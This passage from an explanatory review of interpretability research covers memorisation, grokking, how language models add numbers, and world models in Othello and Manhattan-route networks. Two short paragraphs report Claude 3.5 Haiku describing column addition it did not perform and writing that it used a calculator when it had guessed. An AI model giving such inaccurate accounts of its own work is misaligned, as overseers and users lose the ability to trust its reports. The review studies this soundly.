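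The researchers also predicted that grokking could go into reverse. They took networks that had learned all the sums perfectly and went on training them on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to almost nothing. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the size at which this happened, as they had also predicted. The networks lost the rule even though every sum in the subset agreed with it, because weight decay favours smaller weights, and storing a few answers took smaller weights than computing them.

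Close to the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the network's answers. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, and at least six levelled off at middling accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83%. Their theory allows for such cases but doesn't require them, and six in 200 is not many.

The prediction of the reversal is impressive, because nobody had reported one and the theory predicted roughly where it would occur. The theory is a less complete answer to the puzzle about random labels. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other technique for discouraging overfitting. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has an effect similar to that of weight decay. Something besides weight decay must help image networks generalise, because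 Zhang and colleagues' main network did almost as well on new images without weight decay (85.75%) as with it (86.03%).

### Looking for the memorising weights in language models

Varma and colleagues don't expect large models to change so abruptly. Modular addition has only two kinds of solution: a general one that is efficient but learned slowly, and a memorising one that is less efficient but learned quickly. A language model, however, needs many circuits of every degree of generality. Researchers have therefore tried to separate memorising weights from general ones in trained models.

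*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the study that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, splits each block of weights into components and estimates how sharply changing each one would raise the model's average error over many texts. A component that serves a single memorised passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly affects the average, while one that serves many texts affects the average consistently. Removing the components with little effect on the average should therefore remove memorised material and leave the rest intact.

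The first test used an image network whose training labels were 10% random. Before the change, the network gave the memorised random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5%, and for 66.5% it gave the true label, which had never been paired with that image in training. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently the network could already recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had overridden this.

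They then edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.4% of the training passages it had previously reproduced word for word, and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Its predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse, and its other abilities declined to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
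|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on which singer leads which band changed little, while accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%. The edit also damaged arithmetic, though the model could still set up a sum correctly. Given a problem about sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same reasoning as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260.

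The method can't establish that the model had memorised its sums, because a general procedure for adding would also have little effect on the average error if most texts contain no sums. Merullo and colleagues similarly say that the components they removed could hold a precise mechanism for arithmetic instead of stored answers. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised passages permanently, since such material tends to come back with further training.

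Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced passages that the Pythia models had memorised back through training. Their results suggest that language models don't go through the neat sequence of the modular adders, because memorising and learning grammar went on together. In the billion-parameter model, the memorised passages stood out from similar ones within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000 the model correctly predicted more than 80% of their tokens, and its score on a test of basic grammar was only then reaching its first plateau.

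Eichin and colleagues also found that training on other text constantly weakens the model's memory of passages that occur many times in the data, so the model needs repetition to keep them. Passages memorised from five or fewer appearances mostly escaped this interference. The researchers could remove the memorised passages from the finished model by changing a small set of parameters, largely in the lower layers. Merullo and colleagues had got their best results in layers 23 to 25, so researchers have not agreed on where language models store memorised text, and the answer may differ between models or methods. Eichin and colleagues' study is also small, with 32 passages of each type.

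Two other studies bear on how far memorisation and generalisation compete. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way to vary how strongly training pushes language models to memorise. More pressure increased memorisation, while the models' outputs on unseen examples stayed stable. In models that generate images, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used a different measure of curvature to detect that a model has shifted to memorising. But this measure couldn't show exactly when memorisation begins or how often the model copies any particular image.

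### The same network before and after

The network that adds modulo 113 offers a clearer comparison than any language model. At epoch 1,400 it mostly reproduces memorised answers, and by epoch 14,000 it mostly computes them. One can apply each of the three proposals about what Block's machine lacks to the network at both stages.

The two points differ most clearly in generalisation, since accuracy on new sums is low at the first and nearly perfect at the second. A drawback of testing generalisation is that the result depends on a system's history, but here the training sums are the same at both points, so the improvement must come from a change in the processing.

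Measuring compression gives the same result, provided one measures the network's method and not its number of weights, which never changes. The memorising network has to hold something separate for each of about 3,830 sums, while the later one holds positions for 113 numbers and combines any two of them in the same way. The later network still fails Choi's strict test, which allows no growth in a system's description, because a larger modulus would need more positions. But the number of positions grows only in proportion to the modulus, while the table of sums grows with its square.

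The later network's causal structure includes shared parts, which Block's tree lacks. The position of 50 on a dial plays the same role in every sum that includes 50, and deleting the dials ruins all the answers. At epoch 1,400, deleting them makes almost no difference to the sums the network has memorised. Those sums also share weights, but addition doesn't determine which sums share which.

Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) combines two of these ideas. On his account, a system understands something to the degree that it has a compact internal model of real regularities and can use it to make reliable predictions, and a system that only memorises understands nothing. By that standard, the network comes to understand addition modulo 113 but nothing else, and it is no more intelligent than a pocket calculator.

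The three proposals agree here because the general circuit uses the same parts for many sums, which makes it efficient and also lets it answer new sums correctly. Their agreement is good evidence that memorising and computing are different things for a network to do, rather than two descriptions of the same weights. It can't show which of the three matters most, because that would require a case where they disagree.

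For a while, how well the network generalises doesn't show how it computes its answers. At epoch 9,000 it already relies on the dials for its training sums, yet it still gets most new sums wrong. Its poor generalisation would suggest that it is a memoriser, but deleting the dials would show that a general circuit is at work. Someone who judged by answers alone would be wrong about both Block's imagined machine, which behaves perfectly without the right processing, and this network, which has much of the right processing but behaves badly.

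## How language models add numbers

Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on addition modulo 113. A language model learns to add from ordinary text, so it might end up with stored sums, a general method or something in between. Even fairly small language models can usually add two-digit numbers without writing out any working. In 2024 and 2025, three groups of researchers looked inside models to find out how. One group found a bag of heuristics, another found a small stored table combined with a rough estimate, and the third found an algorithm.

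### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave each model addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, using numbers small enough to be single tokens (up to 1,000 in the smaller Llama model). They kept only the problems the model got right, to study how it produces correct answers.

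They found the circuit by swapping activity between prompts. For instance, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this shifted the model from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention heads, the components that copy information from one place in the text to another, mattered. These heads brought the numbers and the operator to the equals sign, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with all its activity replaced by averages and 1 is the intact model.

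They then looked at individual units, or neurons, in those layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them follow a recognisable rule. Some are active when one of the numbers in the problem lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, for instance when it is even. Others depend on the result. One neuron in the smaller Llama model is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to 226 − 68. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The matches were fairly loose, since the procedure required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the rule.

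Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still got most of the problems that fitted the rule right, because several rules apply to each problem and the others still favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons from each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

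The models' mistakes also differ from those of a table, which fails when an entry is missing. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more of the smaller Llama model's rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the neurons together gave the right answer less support. The researchers had expected that the model might fail on problems to which too few rules applied.

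The researchers also found nothing like grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and they saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Their experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter and that each responds to a limited pattern, but weaker evidence that the rules are unrelated to one another. Someone who examined the modulo-113 network one neuron at a time would also find hundreds of neurons with simple repeating patterns, and could easily miss that the neurons together carry out a rotation.

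### An estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, units that tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced the answer, then checked the result by changing the matching activity in the original model. They estimate that this method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their published examples are successes, not a fair sample.

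Researchers found two main paths in a model adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

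Like the rules about endings and sizes for two-digit sums, this method needs only a rough estimate of the sum. Any estimate within 4 of the true sum gives the right answer. But if the estimate were 89, the model would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, which is also what a person would get by forgetting to carry.

This method has no separate carry. The tens digit comes from the estimate, which already takes the whole numbers roughly into account, whereas in column addition the 6 and the 9 affect the tens digit through the carried 1. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

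A different swap, replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 1 and 2, would distinguish the two methods more clearly. If the feature did the job of the units column, there would be no carry and the answer would be 83. If it supplied only the last digit, the answer would be 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

The way neurons work helps explain why a model might store pairs of digits. A simple neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one neuron had to detect sums ending in 5, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Its combined total for these two sums is the same as for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, because both pairs of sums use the same four digits. If the neuron responds to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must therefore also respond to at least one of the other two, which end in 4 and 6. The model can avoid this by detecting particular pairs first and grouping them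 by the last digit of their sum in a later layer.

The features in the imitating network have the same limitation, so they might show a table of pairs even if the real model combined the digits in some other way, such as by multiplying.

### One small table in many places

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one example, the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

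The same feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements. The current measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that the current one will end at minute 45. In all these cases, the model has to recognise that it should add and work out which numbers to add before it can use the stored pair. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this.

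The result of a stored pair can be an intermediate step rather than the final answer. When the model completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, the features for 4 + 5 favour answering 9. But other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

This separation between choosing a sum and working it out fits other research. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models solve word problems by first representing the operation abstractly and then carrying it out.

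### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In all three, the activity for a number looks like a point on a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and eight more give its position on four dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. As in the modulo-113 network, adding two numbers means adding their positions on each dial and ignoring full turns.

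| Marks on the dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The dial with 100 marks could in principle give the answer on its own, but the smaller dials help distinguish neighbouring answers such as 94 and 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the activity for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Inserting the full activity raised the score by up to 8.34 points, and inserting the nine helix coordinates alone raised it by up to 7.21. Inserting a fit based on nine powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. Deleting the helix from the activity did about as much damage as deleting all of the activity for that number.

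They also found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They couldn't find the calculation that combines the two original helices, which is the most important step. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities like those in the modulo-113 network, but they haven't confirmed this.

The helix also explains some other tasks less well than addition. On whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving simple equations, it did worse than a standard statistical summary of the activity with the same number of coordinates. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model combines.

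### Whether the three accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark found an algorithm, but both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the different findings. The two descriptions are compatible, because a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic and can also help mark position 5 on the dial with ten marks.

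In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the two descriptions can fit the same neurons. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that the model relies on heavily to add. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%.

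The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each of six dials. Individually, they look like heuristics. In questions about the time of day, for example, one neuron combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of five with a signal that the number of added hours leaves remainder 1 when divided by five. But each neuron in a group also pushes the activity in some direction on its dial, and these pushes add up to an arrow that points to the right answer. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more weight to wrong answers next to the right one.

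Neurons in this model multiply two totals, so they avoid the limitation that keeps a simple neuron from detecting every sum ending in 5. A different model might need more stored pairs to do the same task.

Feucht and colleagues also found that the model uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of these cases the copied activity showed that it had correctly reached 30 and then failed to convert the number into a month.

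For short sums, the three accounts mostly seem to describe one kind of mechanism at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe single neurons, Lindsey and colleagues describe groups of features that do one job, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the pattern the groups produce. "Bag of heuristics" understates how well the parts fit together, and "algorithm" suggests an exactness these models lack. The match isn't complete, because Anthropic's researchers found features for numbers that begin with certain digits, and dials don't describe those features well. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons are organised in the same way.

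Learning to add does not always lead to dials either. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), for models trained from scratch on addition alone, the result depends on how they split numbers into tokens. If a sum takes several tokens, each token requires modular addition, and dials appear. If it takes one, several strategies work, and whether dials appear depends on chance and the training method.

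### Longer sums and written working

Combining an estimate with a last digit can't work for very long numbers, because the estimate would still have to be within 4 of the true sum. For ten-digit numbers, that means an error of less than one part in a billion. A model has to process such numbers in pieces. *"Close enough?"* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as a single token.

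Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a quantity they call the carry potential,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry.

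For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential Φ for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. A slightly inaccurate estimate of Φ would still give the right carry here. But if Φ were 0.99, an estimate 0.02 too high would give a carry of 1 instead of 0, and the hundreds digit would be wrong by one. This fits the model's mistakes, which are typically off by one and tend to occur when Φ is close to a whole number.

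Wen and colleagues could often read the right digit from the model's activity even when it wrote the wrong one, and they corrected many mistakes by comparing two of its internal signals. Most of their evidence comes from probes and maps of the activity, so it is weaker than evidence from a swap. Still, it suggests a model that handles digits separately can have something like a carry. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their own results might not apply to such models.

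When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the features that produced its answer were the same as before, including the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add through separate changes that training made to its weights.

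This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer. If a model writes its working first, the working becomes part of the input for the next step, and the written 1 can be a real carry. Researchers could test this by changing the 1 to a 0 and checking whether the answer drops to 85. If it does, the model is doing column addition in its written working and needs to do only small sums internally, such as 6 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 1.

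The steps a model writes out don't always play this role. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a problem where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but tracing its computation showed that it had guessed incorrectly.

There is less evidence about larger models. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but none of these studies looks inside a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

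### What the model retrieves and what it works out

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model retrieves the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It also seems to retrieve a rough fact about size, that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The researchers didn't find a stored fact that 36 + 59 is 95. The model gets 95 by combining the two results, each of which it also uses for many other sums.

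The table of endings has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, or 55 if pairs such as 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 share an entry. A table of all two-digit sums has 10,000 entries, and one for three-digit numbers has about a million. The table of endings stays the same size however long the numbers get, as does the set of digit sums that people remember for column addition.

Two-digit sums are a weak test of generalisation, because a model has probably seen most of them in training. The citations and the questions about months are better tests, because the model has to find the sum for itself. They suggest that what it has learned about adding carries over well to new settings. It carries over less well to longer numbers, though Qwen3-4B's wrong answers there are mostly close to the right answer.

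The mechanism falls between a lookup table and column addition in how much it compresses. The smaller Llama model uses about 3,200 important neurons for addition, while there are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total of no more than 1,000. Each neuron must therefore serve many sums, although the two counts can't be fairly compared in bits because each neuron has thousands of weights. The estimate of size is less compact, because longer numbers need more and finer size rules. For that reason, the whole mechanism would probably count as memorising under Choi's strict test, even though the table of endings never has to grow.

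The causal evidence is the strongest. Changing one entry in Block's tree affects only one case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the entry for 6 and 9 changed the year in a citation, and the same entry should affect 200 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same 28 neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Block's tree has no shared parts like these, although column addition would have different ones.

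### Tricks, and what the philosophers would make of them

The "bag of heuristics" works differently from the "bag of tricks" in Block's smaller machine, despite the similar name. The key-word rules in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist compete, and each produces a whole reply that has little to do with what the sentence means. The rules for adding work together. Each one leaves many answers open, and the right answer is the one that most of them support. The rule about endings also uses exactly the digits that determine the last digit of the sum. For that digit, a table of 100 entries avoids the combinatorial explosion, which Block thought tricks could only postpone.

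Block could accept all this without calling the model intelligent, because adding is a narrow skill. But his argument against a complete table doesn't apply to a model that adds this way. Levesque would have more reason to say that the model can add, since his pamphlet also combines a table of digit sums with a way of using it. He might hesitate to say so for long sums, because the pamphlet's method is exact at any length. A model that correctly writes out column addition and relies on what it has written comes much closer to following the pamphlet.

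The helix seems to meet Yetman's conditions for representation. It carries information about a number, the model uses that information across many sums, and changing the helix changes the answer. Kambhampati could still call the model's use of stored pairs approximate retrieval, but the model retrieves by the features that determine the right answer, so the label is a weak criticism. Beckmann and Queloz can give the model partial credit for understanding a principle, since a few shared parts connect many sums. They can also point out that the parts are approximate and that no single rule yields every answer.

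An interpretationist would normally judge the model by how well it answers, and would credit it with knowing that 36 + 59 is 95. The model's explanation of its method is harder to interpret. If the model believed it had carried the 1, that would explain what it wrote, but the belief would be false, and only someone who had looked inside the model could know that.

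## Game and map models: an inner picture of the world or many local rules

A sum depends only on its two numbers, but whether a move in a board game is legal depends on the moves before it. A system that predicts legal moves therefore seems to need a world model, an internal state that tracks the situation behind the data, such as the position on the board. Researchers have trained networks on game moves, taxi routes and planetary orbits to find out whether they form such a model. The networks predicted very accurately in all three cases, and closer tests changed what people could conclude from that accuracy.

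### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

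In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Each token was one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the model had to predict the next token. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that C4 is next to B4. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

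To check whether the model had simply memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but only 0.02% of the new copy's predictions were illegal moves.

That rules out a stored list of games. But Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so training may still have included games that passed through some of the test positions. A rule about one corner of the board also works equally well in games that begin with C5, even if the model learned it from other games. As with two-digit sums, the model may still rely on heuristics even though it succeeds on unseen inputs.

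### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong on the trained network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A more powerful probe might be computing some of the board state itself. But linear probes also succeed if they are trained to label each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, as Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so these labels are enough to work out which moves are legal. Converting them to black and white also requires checking whose turn it is.

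Li and colleagues then changed the board inside the network. If the probe showed a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe showed a black one, and did the same in each later layer. They checked whether the model now predicted the moves that would be legal with a black disc there. They tested 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. Measured against the altered boards, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones before the intervention, and 0.12 and 0.06 after it. The impossible positions are the harder test, because nothing like them occurs in the training data.

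A network can represent the board without using it to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes can read the board even in a one-layer network, but that only deep networks use it this way. The original result also doesn't seem to depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that they learned very similar representations of the board.

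According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the work on Othello-GPT supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". The paper accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, and that one may call this understanding if the word means only that. But a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still lack a way to acquire another.

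### Many local rules

The probes and interventions don't show how the network works out the board. A person would start with the four discs in the middle and update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work this way.

Lin and colleagues found evidence that the network applies many local rules instead. One rule is that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is a reasonable guess because a move at the end of a row often flips discs along it. When the guess is wrong, later layers correct it, and the network takes longer to reach the right answer. More generally, the network's estimate for a square often rises and falls from layer to layer before it settles.

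The network then has to work out from the board which moves are legal. A move to the corner square A1 is legal if B1 holds an opponent's disc and C1 holds one of yours, or if B1 and C1 hold opponent's discs and D1 holds one of yours, and so on. There are six such patterns along the row, six along the column and six along the diagonal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns for the whole board. They found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of the patterns for a particular move, with very few mistakes over 60,000 positions. Neurons of this kind in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of all the patterns.

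Removing these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. Removing those in the last layer raised it by 15 points, so those neurons normally lower the move's probability. Lin and colleagues suspect that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. That is useful because corners are never playable in the first few moves but often become available later.

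Lin and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT probably learned "a bag of independent heuristics", though they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. Their description fits the first step, working out the board, better than the second, finding the legal moves. The rules for working out the board are heuristics because each is only usually right. The 1,036 patterns for finding legal moves are together exactly the game's rule for legal moves, written out separately for every square and direction.

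A commenter under the post similarly points out that an ordinary short program for checking legal moves makes the processor carry out a long series of local checks. If the processor did them all at once, an observer could easily mistake them for a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether some short description generates all the rules. Such a description exists for the patterns, but nobody has found one for the rules that work out the state of the board.

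Another commenter doubts that a network of this design could do much better. It can't work out each board from the one before, because the layers that would use the earlier board have already run by the time that board is fully computed.

### Why both descriptions can be true

Othello-GPT can have a real representation of the board even if it builds that representation from heuristics. Whether an internal state represents the board depends on what information it carries and how the rest of the network uses that information, not on how the network computes the state. Similarly, a map pieced together from sailors' rough reports is still a map if ships steer by it, although it is likely to have mistakes on coasts that few sailors visited.

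The two processes also overlap. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activity passed between layers to scratch paper, where some layers are still filling in the board while others already use it. This helps explain why Li and colleagues had to change several layers. Changing one layer had some effect, but later layers could partly restore the original board from information the change hadn't touched.

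Researchers have found more than local rules in game-playing networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger player of a harder game, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that it represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

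Predicting legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

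They therefore look at longer continuations. In the same-place test, two routes through a city lead to the same place, so the same onward routes should be possible after both. A model fails if it treats one place as two. In the different-places test, the routes lead to different places, so some onward route should be possible after one but not the other. A model fails this test if it treats two places as one.

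Vafa and colleagues used taxi records and a street map to produce millions of routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random ones. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal. When tested on pairs of points with no journeys between them in its training data, the first model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from this model's activity 91% of the time.

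The new tests gave very different results. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the driver had met a detour. They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello models, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Training data | Same-place test | Different-places test | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
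|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

A perfect score on either test is 1, and the different-places column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the model recognised. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%.

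Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by a model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route needed it. For the model trained on random routes, the map had streets that passed over other streets, and some that were labelled "north-west" but ran east. A few random errors wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

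This is strong evidence against a coherent map, but it doesn't show that the model is useless off the usual route. The model behind the impossible map was also the one that handled detours well, producing valid routes 74% of the time when each turn had a 75% chance of being a detour. Its middling score on the same-place test may partly reflect the test's strictness. A pair of routes fails if the model allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after the first route but not after the second.

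In both settings, the model trained on random data did better. It also had far more data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. A third taxi model learned from 31 million nearly shortest routes, ten times as many as the shortest-route model had, and did no better with detours. The variety of the random data is a more likely explanation, because sensible drivers and expert players rarely end up in unusual positions, and a model can predict them well using rules that fail there.

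### From orbits to forces

Another way to test for a world model is to see whether a network can use it for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, take their example from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that also applies to much else,

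F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them.

They trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions match exactly). They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

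The researchers included two true forces from each test system in the further training, so that only the distance still varied. This allowed for the fact that a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which might otherwise have made the task unfair. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by training them further on small sets of positions with arbitrary labels. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one kind of network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the resulting board still had the correct legal moves, which was enough for the network's original task of predicting moves.

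Their other results are more favourable to the networks. A transformer already trained on legal moves reached 95.6% accuracy at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So the pretrained transformer had learned a good deal about the board that helped with a new question.

Othello-GPT's near-perfect scores in 2024 are compatible with the weaker results of 2025 because the earlier tests examined what a finished network predicts, while the later ones examined what it learns next from a few examples. A network may use an accurate representation of the board to predict moves without building on it in further training.

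### Replies and larger models

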